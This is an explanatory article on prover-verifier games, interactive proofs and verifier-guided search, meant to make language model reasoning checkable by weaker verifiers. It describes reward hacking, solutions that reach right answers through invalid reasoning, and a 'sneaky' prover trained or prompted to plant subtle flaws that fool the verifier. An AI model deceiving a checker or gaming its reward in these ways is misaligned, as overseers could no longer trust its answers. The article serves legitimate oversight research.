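# Prover-verifier games and verifier-guided search for language model reasoning

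## Solving a problem and checking a solution

A prover-verifier game trains a language model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier reads each solution and accepts or rejects it. Training sometimes rewards the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts and sometimes for incorrect ones that it accepts, so the verifier also trains on solutions written to fool it. Engineers also use verifiers outside these games. They sample many solutions to one problem and keep the one that the verifier scores highest, or they use the scores to guide a search through partial solutions. Most of the experiments involve mathematics and programming. The wider aim is to let people rely on answers that they could not have worked out themselves.

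### A number and its factors

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school contest from around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051. He could have tried every divisor up to the square root, which is just under 90. Instead he spent a couple of minutes looking for a cleverer method, began dividing too late and missed the problem. The cleverer method was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Trying the primes in order takes 22 failed divisions before reaching 83, while confirming the answer takes one multiplication.

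The person who offers the factors is the prover, and the person who multiplies them is the verifier. The prover claims that 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The verifier does not need to know how the prover found 83 and 97, or to believe that the prover is honest. If the prover offers 83 × 91, the verifier gets 7,553 and rejects it. If the prover claims that 8,053 is composite, no pair of smaller whole numbers will pass the check, because 8,053 is prime.

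This procedure is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim, which holds here because every composite number has factors to show. Soundness means that no prover, however able or dishonest, can get the verifier to accept a false claim. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds its game for neural networks on these two definitions. Soundness is much harder to test because it covers every possible prover, while completeness requires only that some prover can succeed. A verifier needs both properties, since it could be complete just by accepting every claim, or sound just by rejecting every claim. A rejection does not show that the claim is false, because a lazy prover may fail to find the factors of 8,051.

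### From certificates to conversations

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, formalizes this asymmetry. In *The P versus NP Problem*, Cook (2022) describes NP as the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A string w belongs to the set L exactly when it has a certificate y with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ and R(w, y). Here k is a fixed number, the bars denote length, and R is a checking procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. For composite numbers, R(a, b) holds when b lies strictly between 1 and a and divides a. The class P contains the problems that a computer can decide in polynomial time without a certificate. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question. Cook reports that most complexity theorists believe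 they differ. If they do, some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

Mathematicians now have a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a number is composite, but it does not produce the factors. Finding the factors still appears to be hard, and much of the internet's security depends on that difficulty. The gap in the example is therefore between finding 83 × 97 and checking it, rather than in deciding whether the number is composite.

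An NP proof is a single message. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also let the verifier toss coins and ask questions, an idea they first presented in 1985. They wanted a proof system in which true theorems have proofs, false ones do not, and checking is quick however long the proof took to find. The verifier runs in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power.

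One of their examples uses remainders on division by a fixed number x. The prover claims that a certain y, which shares no factor with x, is not the remainder of any square. The verifier secretly picks a random z that also shares no factor with x, then tosses a coin. It sends the remainder of z² on heads or of z² × y on tails, and asks the prover which one it sent. If the claim is true, only the first is the remainder of a square, so a powerful enough prover can tell them apart. If the claim is false, both are remainders of random squares and the prover can only guess. The verifier needs to trust only its own coin tosses, not the prover, because a cheating prover answers n such questions correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for twenty questions.

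The definitions allow for small errors of this kind. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, require that the verifier accept a true claim from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c and reject a false claim from any prover with probability at least 1 − ε_s, where ε_c + ε_s < 1. The last condition rules out a verifier that ignores the proof and accepts at random with probability p, because it would have ε_c = 1 − p and ε_s = p, which add up to 1. In their running example, a weak but trusted model has to decide whether a strong model's code meets its specification, though it could not have written the code itself. No theorem fixes the two error rates in this case, so researchers have to measure them against whatever provers they can find or train, and a better prover may find a weakness in the verifier that earlier ones missed.

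### How a language model writes and learns

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. It usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so the answer depends on these steps. The probability of a whole solution y to a problem x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … Because the draws are random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The chance of making an error also grows with the number of steps. If a model got each of 100 necessary steps right with probability 0.99, independently, it would get all of them right only about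 37% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples several solutions to a problem, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, to make solutions with above-average reward more probable and the rest less probable. In mathematics, the simplest reward is 1 when the final answer matches the known correct answer (the ground-truth label) and 0 when it does not. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, and training strengthens any method that earned the reward. When that method is one nobody intended, researchers call it reward hacking.

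KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far such training has moved a model from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one, KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the solutions y that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour solutions that the starting model rarely produced. Suppose the starting model solves a problem half the time, and the trained model always solves it, with the correct solutions in the same proportions as before. Every solution the trained model writes is then twice as probable as it was, so the divergence is log 2, or one bit. Trainers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, because the reward only approximates what they want, and a model that can move any distance from its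 starting point has more room to exploit the difference.

### The generation-verification gap

Researchers call the advantage of checking over solving the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that the term covers different things. In problems like factoring, the gap exists because checking takes less computation than solving. With facts, it resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list, and with matters of taste, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. To study facts, they further trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on invented statements such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. Across the families, the models could judge a proposed answer before they could produce the right one. But after the researchers replaced a fact with a new version,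 models that produced the new answer could still accept the old one as well when judging answers.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports a starker separation between checking and solving. Models learned to verify Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start) even though they could not generate them.

The apparent size of the gap between solving and checking depends heavily on which wrong answers the test includes. Davidson and colleagues remark that a model can reject Banana as the capital of France much more easily than it can reject London. A deceptive prover will offer a plausible wrong answer such as London.

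Checking a solution can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares a question with many correct answers to a large dartboard, which is easier to hit than a small one, though its exact edge may still be hard to draw. Similarly, a verifier has to judge any kind of proof it receives, while the prover only has to write the kind it knows best.

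The most important failure in written reasoning is a long argument with one well-hidden error. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that a single false intermediate claim can make a whole proof unsound while the rest remains locally valid. The verifier cannot check a few steps and extrapolate, because a proof can fail on one step even if the other two hundred are sound.

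*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often current models miss such errors. Experts with PhD-level training marked 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and models judged whether each proof was valid. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, so its ε_c is about 0.04 and its ε_s about 0.62. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. When rejections counted only if the model gave the right reasons, GPT-5.5's rejection rate fell to 55.1%.

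These figures probably overstate the error rate on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a model's repeated checks had disagreed. But nobody wrote the proofs to deceive a verifier, and a prover trying to do so might cause more errors. The team's own automatic checker runs eight separate passes and accepts a proof only if all eight approve it. This improves soundness but reduces completeness, because one mistaken objection is enough to reject a valid proof.

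Skipped steps also make checking harder. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to supply the missing part of a proof, and their accuracy fell as the gap widened and as the number of available axioms grew. A verifier faces much the same task when a solution skips a large step. It has to find the missing argument before it can judge the written one, which means solving the problem again.

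Formal proofs are easier to check because they are written in a language so explicit that a program can verify every step. Translating a proof into that language can take a lot of work. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) released a set of model-written arguments but warned readers not to take any of them as correct yet. They were still sorting the right proofs from the wrong ones, and the formalisation, partly done by hand, was taking much longer than they had expected. A person also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original.

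### Right answers and right reasoning

Crossing out the 6 in the numerator and denominator of 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but doing the same to 26/64 gives 2/4, which is wrong. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use the first fraction to illustrate a correct final answer that rests on invalid reasoning. Researchers call such a solution a false positive because it passes when only the answer is checked (*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025).

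Mang and colleagues read solutions from a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers. Some solutions divided by a quantity without checking that it was not zero, and others claimed a general rule after testing a few cases. Some contained what the researchers call miracle steps, where a confused derivation jumps to the correct result. To find out where those results came from, the researchers had the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its top 64 candidate answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other false positives, meaning solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model partly remembered answers from its earlier training. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. At the least, the written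 chain of thought did not always produce the answer.

Stronger models also reached correct answers through bad reasoning. On 32 questions where every correct answer from the small model was a false positive, GPT-5 reasoned badly in 4 of its 29 correct answers and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. The choice of questions raises these rates, so they don't represent mathematics in general. When the team trained the small model with rewards for reasoning that met a problem-specific marking scheme, the share of problems from a 2024 competition that it solved soundly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

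Anyone reporting a verifier's accuracy needs to specify whether "correct" refers to the final answer or to the reasoning. Someone who needs only a numerical answer may not care how the model reached it. But a proof has no separate final answer to compare with a key, and a flawed method that reaches the right answer on one problem may fail on the next.

### Training signal or selector

One way to use a verifier is to make its score the reward during training, which is useful for problems that have no reference answer. Reinforcement learning then changes the model to favor whatever outputs earn high scores, including those that score well only because the verifier made a mistake.

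Once the model is in use, the verifier can instead select among its solutions. The model, here called the generator, samples several solutions, the verifier scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The generator's weights don't change. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others, ten attempts include at least one correct solution about 89% of the time, but the verifier still has to identify it. Verifier errors are harmful here too, because a wrong solution with an unusually high score is chosen over a correct one with an ordinary score. The prover-verifier game uses the verifier during training, but it also keeps training the verifier, on wrong solutions that a prover wrote to get past it.

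## The prover-verifier game and who moves first

Anil and colleagues turned completeness and soundness into a training objective for two neural networks. Both networks work on a yes-or-no question about an input x, such as whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. As in an NP proof, the prover reads x and sends a single message, z. The verifier reads z and as much of x as its design allows, then gives a probability q that the answer is yes. Nobody specifies the message format, so the networks have to arrive at one during training, and the question is when that format will amount to a proof.

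### Two losses

A loss is a number that measures failure, and training adjusts a network's weights to reduce it. Let y be the correct answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let p_v(y | x, z) be the probability that the verifier gives to that answer. The losses are averages, written E, over inputs and messages:

L_v = E[−log p_v(y | x, z)] for the verifier

L_p = E[−log p_v(1 | x, z)] for the prover

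The verifier's loss is zero when the verifier gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The prover's loss has the same form, but it depends on the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

When the correct answer is yes, both losses equal −log q. If q is 0.9, each network loses 0.15 bits (taking logarithms to base 2), and any message that raises q helps both. When the correct answer is no, the prover still loses −log q but the verifier loses −log(1 − q). At q = 0.9 the prover loses 0.15 bits and the verifier 3.32, and at q = 0.1 the two losses swap. The same objective therefore makes the prover cooperate on true claims and deceive on false ones. Cooperation improves completeness because the prover gains by finding messages that the verifier can recognise as proof. The verifier also has to learn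 to reject the best imitations of proof that the prover can produce, which improves soundness. Later work on language models gives these two jobs to separate roles, a helpful prover and a sneaky one.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Each network's best strategy depends on what the other does, so the losses alone don't determine where training should end. A strategy here is a rule for responding to any input, fixed by the network's weights, w_p for the prover and w_v for the verifier.

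In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can reduce its loss by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, w_p* minimises L_p(w_p, w_v*) over all w_p, and w_v* minimises L_v(w_p*, w_v) over all w_v.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by committing to a strategy, and the other follows with its best response. Let BR(w_v) be the prover's best response to w_v. In the verifier-leading equilibrium, w_v* minimises L_v(BR(w_v), w_v), and w_p* = BR(w_v*). The test for a Nash equilibrium varies the verifier while holding the prover fixed, whereas the test for a verifier-leading equilibrium lets the prover readjust after every change to the verifier. A verifier that does well only against its current opponent will fail the second test.

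Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity that equilibria are unique. Hammond and Adam-Day drop that assumption in their definition and judge the leader's strategy by the follower's best response that is worst for the leader.

### Eight orders of play

The players can commit simultaneously, or either can go first. The problem instance, meaning an input together with its correct answer, can appear before or after their moves, or between them if they move in turn, which makes eight possible games. For each game, Anil and colleagues examined whether equilibrium is necessary and whether it is sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. It is necessary if every such protocol is an equilibrium, so the players have no incentive to leave one once training reaches it. It is sufficient if every equilibrium is such a protocol, so any equilibrium that training finds will be complete and sound.

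| Order of play | Necessary | Sufficient | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both together, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Instance, then both together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
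| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier accounts for four of the eight. If the instance appears before the verifier commits, the verifier can always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is right for that instance, and get zero loss without reading the message. This is like training a network on a single labelled example, which it can memorise. Making the verifier commit to one set of weights for all instances fixes this.

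The other two failures are easier to see in a problem small enough to work by hand.

### The erasure channel by hand

In information theory, a binary erasure channel delivers a bit either intact or as a blank. Anil and colleagues used one in a game where x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier has to predict x from the message alone. The prover may send the true bit or a blank, but it can't send the wrong bit, so a message of 1 proves that x is 1. In the good protocol, the prover sends 1 whenever x is 1, and the verifier answers yes only when it receives a 1.

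Let a be the probability that the prover sends 1 when x is 1, and b the probability that it sends 0 when x is 0. It sends a blank the rest of the time. The verifier's best response is q = 1 when it receives a 1 and q = 0 when it receives a 0. When it receives a blank, its best q is the share of blanks sent when x = 1, which is (1 − a)/(2 − a − b).

If the prover has to commit first and always sends the true bit, the verifier will learn to reject every 0, and the prover's loss on those inputs will be −log 0, which is infinite. If it sends only blanks, the verifier can do no better than q = ½, and the prover loses one bit each time. No mixture of the two improves on this. Half of the inputs are 1s, so the verifier's best responses average ½ whatever the prover does, and because −log q is convex, its average is lowest when q is always ½. The prover therefore sends only blanks, and the verifier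 can only guess. Anil and colleagues call this flood-the-zone, after the disinformation tactic of putting out so much material that people can't tell what is true. The result depends on the log loss. If the prover lost 1 − q instead, all its strategies would give it the same average loss.

If the prover and verifier commit at the same time, the prover takes the verifier's responses as given. They start at a = b = ½, where the verifier answers a blank with q = ½. When x is 1, sending the 1 gives the prover no loss, while a blank gives a loss of one bit, so a rises. When x is 0, sending the 0 gives a far larger loss than the one bit from a blank, so b falls. A shrinking share of blanks then comes from x = 1. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the verifier's best q on a blank is 0.1, which gives the prover even more reason to send the proof when there is one. The process ends with a = 1 and the verifier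 rejecting every blank.

From the same starting point, the prover has opposite incentives for changing a in the two games. Let u = (1 − b)/(1 − a), the ratio of blanks sent on x = 0 to blanks sent on x = 1. Using natural logarithms and dropping a constant factor, the slope of the prover's loss as a increases is −log(1 + u) when the verifier's responses are fixed. When the prover commits first and accounts for the verifier's reaction, the slope is u − log(1 + u). At a = b = ½, the slopes are −0.69 and +0.31. The extra u arises because each blank sent on a true claim makes blanks more believable on false ones. The slopes have opposite signs for every positive u because 0 < log(1 + u) < u.

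The game can still fail when the prover and verifier commit together, because it has another Nash equilibrium, in which the verifier gives q = ½ to every message, including 1, and the prover sends only blanks. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, since the verifier ignores proofs and the prover's messages carry no information. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the loss, avoids this coordination problem in the erasure channel. Their proof requires that every permitted message starts with positive probability, that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and that a small penalty keeps the verifier's probabilities away from 0 and 1.

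If the verifier commits first, the coordination problem disappears. A verifier that commits to ignoring messages has a loss of one bit per input, while one that commits to answering yes only when it receives a 1 has no loss, because the prover's best response is to send a 1 whenever it can. The useless protocol is therefore not a verifier-leading equilibrium. For this order of play, however, Anil and colleagues showed only that gradient descent converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

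### Why the verifier should lead

The general argument assumes that the verifier can choose a deterministic rule v* that is perfectly complete and sound. If the verifier commits to v*, no message helps the prover on a false claim, so the prover's best response is to send valid proofs of true claims. The verifier's loss is then zero, the lowest possible. Neither player can improve, so the protocol is an equilibrium.

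For the converse, suppose the verifier gives some weight to a rule that is not complete. That rule rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends, so the verifier's loss is above zero. If the verifier gives weight to a rule that is not sound, some message gets a false claim accepted, and a prover playing its best response will send it, so the loss is again above zero. In both cases the verifier could have had zero loss by committing to v*, so an equilibrium verifier gives no weight to either kind of rule. Anil and colleagues also show that every verifier-leading equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is verifier-leading, as the coordination problem shows.

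The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that v* exists. This holds for factoring, where multiplication is such a rule. Nobody has shown that a small network can represent a rule like this for written mathematical arguments, and the theorem doesn't help determine whether one can. The later paper *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) studies a game in which one model solves the problem and another, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier. It proves that every verifier-leading equilibrium is complete, sound and faithful to the original solution, even when the solver is sometimes wrong. This proof also assumes that the verifier could be a perfect classifier.

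The converse also needs a prover that can exploit any weakness in the verifier. A prover that sees the instance before it moves can always do this, because it can choose the most damaging message for that input. A prover that must commit to a single set of weights for all inputs may be unable to produce a message that would fool the verifier on a rare false claim, or may be able to do so only by giving worse proofs for common true ones. It will then not exploit the weakness, and the verifier's loss will not reveal it.

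The verifier's advantage from moving first is specific to this game and these losses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a contest in which a prover, Alice, moves before her opponent, Bob. Alice can win by always answering correctly, however much computing power Bob has, so committing first does not put her at a disadvantage. The construction of Bob's strategy works only after Alice's is fixed.

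### Looking for a plus sign

Finding a verifier-leading equilibrium exactly takes a lot of computation, because each update to the verifier must account for how the prover's best response will change. Anil and colleagues instead trained the two networks with alternating updates to look for a Nash equilibrium, then tested whether the result was also verifier-leading.

The researchers tested the verifier by freezing its weights and giving the prover far more resources. High accuracy during training would not have been enough, since a verifier can score well by relying on a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer. A prover that keeps training against a frozen verifier can drop its tells. In one version of the test, they trained the prover further, which matches the order verifier, prover, instance. In the other, they used a numerical optimiser to adjust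 the prover's message for a particular input, making the verifier as likely as possible to answer yes. That matches the order verifier, instance, prover, and the prover network's limits no longer constrain the test.

The harder of their two tasks, FindThePlus, uses images of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels. Each contains a single 3 × 3 plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier sees the image only through four movable windows, and the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, determines where they go. The researchers first trained the prover to recognise the colour of the plus until it was right about 80% of the time, so that its early messages would contain useful information. Training the prover to convergence before the game made the results worse.

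A protocol based on coordinates emerged. If there was a blue plus, the prover's message directed one of the windows to it. Otherwise, the message directed the verifier to the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

The frozen verifier still accepted every image with a blue plus. Its score for resisting false claims was 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against directly optimised messages. The researchers also trained a comparison verifier with a fully cooperative prover, which was rewarded when the verifier gave the correct answer, whether yes or no. That verifier scored 0 on both tests because it had learned to rely on the messages, and it accepted everything once they were all designed to elicit a yes. With the erasure channel, the scores were likewise 1.0 after the game and 0 after cooperative training.

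The paper's tables label these scores precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), but the captions label them specificity (the share of false claims that the verifier rejects). The scores of zero are consistent only with specificity, because a verifier that accepts every true claim must have a precision above zero. If the two answers were equally common, a verifier that accepts everything would have a precision of one half.

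The FindThePlus scores that Anil and colleagues report also come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and the verifier's robustness fluctuated throughout training. Choosing a checkpoint by its resistance to attack is reasonable if the same attack is available before deployment, but it makes 0.99 a poor guide to what a single run would give. The researchers acknowledge that a message that fools the verifier may exist even if their search didn't find one. The search was at least a strong one for this task, because the messages are lists of numbers that an optimiser can adjust smoothly, whereas written text has to change a whole token at a time.

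How fast each network learns also matters, and theory and practice don't quite agree on this. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a result that training converges near a verifier-leading equilibrium if the prover, as follower, adapts much faster than the verifier and the verifier's updates account for the prover's reaction. In the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues did the opposite and updated the verifier five times for each prover update, which helped stop the verifier from ignoring the messages early on. For FindThePlus, they began with one update each, then increased to as many as 15 prover updates per verifier update once the verifier was doing well. This schedule lets the networks learn to communicate before the verifier faces a faster-adapting prover.

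### When no perfect verifier exists

Hammond and Adam-Day objected to the requirement that v* never make a mistake. Interactive proofs get much of their power from tolerating a small chance of error. If no sequence of coin tosses could make a verifier accept a false claim, then a record of any accepted exchange, including the tosses, would itself be a certificate of the claim, and the protocol could prove only claims in NP. The theorem does not cover the coin-tossing test for non-squares because that test can make mistakes.

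Their Proposition 7 covers verifiers that may err. A protocol counts as valid here if its error rates on true and false claims, ε_c and ε_s, add up to less than 1. The proposition states that for some problems that have a valid protocol, even one with ε_c = 0, being a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid. The losses are averages over inputs, whereas validity has to hold for every input. If some error is unavoidable, the verifier reduces its average loss by concentrating the error on rare inputs.

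A case with three claims is enough to see this. A true claim comes up 10% of the time, a common false claim 80% and a rare false claim 10%. To keep things simple, the prover's message makes no difference, and the verifier picks at random from three rules:

- Rule A rejects everything, so it errs only on the true claim.
- Rule B accepts everything except the rare false claim, so it errs only on the common one.
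- Rule C accepts everything except the common false claim, so it errs only on the rare one.

A verifier that tosses a fair coin between B and C is valid. It always accepts the true claim and accepts each false claim half the time, so ε_c = 0 and ε_s = ½. But it is not an equilibrium, because it is at even odds on 90% of the claims it meets, which gives it an average loss of 0.9 bits. The equilibrium verifier tosses a fair coin between A and C. Its average loss is only 0.2 bits, the lowest that any mixture can reach, because it is always right about the common claim. This verifier is not valid, however, because it accepts the true claim and the rare false claim with the same probability, one half. Its decision therefore doesn't distinguish those two claims, and ε_c + ε_s = 1.

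The original theorem still holds wherever a perfect rule is available, since the verifier can then have zero loss on every input and has no error to shift from one input to another. For the general case, Hammond and Adam-Day restored the equivalence by replacing the average losses with worst-case ones. The verifier's loss becomes ε_c + ε_s, its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false claim, and the prover's loss becomes ε_c − ε_s. In the example, the coin between B and C now gives the verifier a loss of ½ and the coin between A and C gives it a loss of 1, so the verifier prefers the valid protocol. They proved that with these losses, in a game that also allows several rounds of messages, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium, meaning that each player is within a set tolerance of its best result.

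Training for the worst case is much harder than training for the average. A finite set of examples may not include the input on which the verifier does worst, and ordinary training minimises average loss. Hammond and Adam-Day show that ordinary training can be good enough if the worst case in the data is close to the true worst case, and if the strategy with the lowest average loss does nearly as well as possible on the worst example in the data. They note that these conditions don't always hold. As an alternative, they add a third player, an adversary that searches for the true claim and the false claim on which the other two players do worst. The equivalence carries over to that game, but the adversary has to be able to produce any possible input, and training needs the correct answer for each one.

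## Training language models in the game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. In the version that Anil and colleagues trained, the prover always argues for "yes". In this version, the prover solves a grade-school maths problem, choosing both the answer and the argument, and the verifier scores the whole written solution. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, but the verifier is much smaller. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's initial training took about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's. The verifier stands in for a human reader, who would be too slow and expensive to score every solution during training.

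### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues added synthetic problems from ChatGPT to a standard set of grade-school word problems. They randomly split the training problems into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, so the two models never train on the same problem. Every problem has one known answer, and a program marks a solution correct if its final answer matches, whatever the reasoning.

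Both models start out lightly trained on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. A single prover model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prompt asks for a detailed explanation that will help the user understand the problem. The sneaky prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. It tells the model not to point out the flaw and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

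A round has four steps:

1. Collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In round 0 they all come from the starting prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of them, in equal shares. Half of each prover's solutions must be correct and half incorrect, and the number per problem stays the same from round to round.
2. Train the verifier on this mixture, from its starting weights.
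3. Train the prover against the new verifier, from the prover's starting weights and on the prover's half of the problems. Assign the helpful or the sneaky role at random, with equal probability.
4. Stop when the sneaky role's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture and begin the next round.

In some experiments the researchers instead ran step 3 for a fixed number of updates. That step trains the prover with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model. A small KL penalty also keeps the prover near its starting point.

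Only the solutions pass from one round to the next. Each new verifier learns from the errors that fooled earlier ones, so the next prover has to find different errors. Resetting the weights also makes the rounds comparable. If the sneaky role needs more updates to fool the verifier in round 4 than in round 1, a different starting point for the prover can't be the reason.

### The verifier learns by comparison

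The verifier gives a solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z), which can be any real number. Its training compares a correct solution z₊ with an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem:

L = E[−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋))] + λE[V(x, z)²]

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a difference in scores into a probability that the first solution is the correct one. The published formula lacks the first minus sign, but the sign is needed to maximise the likelihood of the right ranking, as the accompanying text describes.

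Suppose the verifier scores four solutions to one problem: A is correct and scores 2, B is wrong and scores 1, C is correct and scores 0, and D is wrong and scores −1. Pairing each correct solution with each wrong one gives four pairs. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.05 for A against D, 0.31 each for A against B and C against D, and 1.31 for C against B. Only the last pair is in the wrong order, and it accounts for two-thirds of the total loss, so training mostly raises C's score and lowers B's.

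Adding 100 to all four scores would leave the first term unchanged, because it depends only on the differences between them. The second term, which has a small weight λ, keeps the scores near zero. In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that a cross-entropy loss, which is computed on each solution separately, led to much the same training behaviour.

### Two rewards for the prover

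The prover's reward depends on both the verifier's score and whether the answer fits the prover's role. A correct answer fits the helpful role, and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role.

The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward starts from a batch of solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Subtracting the batch's average score from each score gives a centred score, V′. The reward is then:

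- V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer fits the role
- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the answer doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the answer fits

The correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward is simpler. It equals the verifier's uncentred score if the answer's correctness matches the prover's role, and a constant penalty if it doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues set the penalty at −2, which in practice was lower than the verifier's scores.

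The four solutions above have an average score of 0.5. If the prover had written them all in one role, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Score | Centred score | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 | −2 |
| B, wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| C, correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

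Under SRC, the helpful prover loses more for C, which is correct but unconvincing, than for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. The theory behind the game requires any answer that fits the prover's role to earn more than any answer that doesn't, a requirement that CGC meets and SRC breaks. SRC reverses the order only up to a point, because a wrong solution with a centred score above 1 would earn the helpful prover less than −1.

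Kirchner and colleagues chose the flat penalty in SRC to put convincingness ahead of fitting the role, and they found that it helped training converge. In the table, D is wrong, as the sneaky role requires, but under SRC it earns no more than C, which is correct and equally unconvincing. The sneaky prover therefore gains nothing from an error until the solution scores above average. Under CGC, D earns −1 and both correct solutions earn −2, so even an unconvincing error immediately raises the reward.

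### Theorem 1 and its missing assumption

Kirchner and colleagues also proved a version of the equilibrium theorem for this game. In the idealised version the verifier's score v lies between 0 and 1. Write r(v, q) for the prover's reward, with q = 1 if the answer fits the role and q = 0 if it doesn't. The theorem places two conditions on r:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

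The verifier's loss is an average over the helpful and sneaky solutions and is zero only if every correct solution scores 1 and every incorrect one scores 0. The prover can be any function that assigns a solution to each problem, and every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. By Theorem 1, a verifier v* and a helpful prover h* are complete and sound if and only if they form a verifier-leading equilibrium with some sneaky prover s*.

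Completeness has a stronger meaning here than before, requiring the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept all of its solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* criticises this definition for mixing checkability with correctness, since a model could get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the rest.

The proof is similar to the one for the yes-or-no game. With a complete and sound pair, the verifier has zero loss and the helpful prover gets r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover can get at most r(0, 1), because every wrong solution scores 0 and a correct solution would get even less. No player can improve, so this is an equilibrium.

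The proof of the converse starts from an equilibrium in which the verifier has zero loss. As in the earlier proof, a verifier that marked down one of the helpful prover's correct solutions, or scored any wrong solution above 0, would have a positive loss once the provers responded optimally. The new case is a helpful prover that gets some problem wrong. It could earn more by switching to a correct solution, so this would not be an equilibrium.

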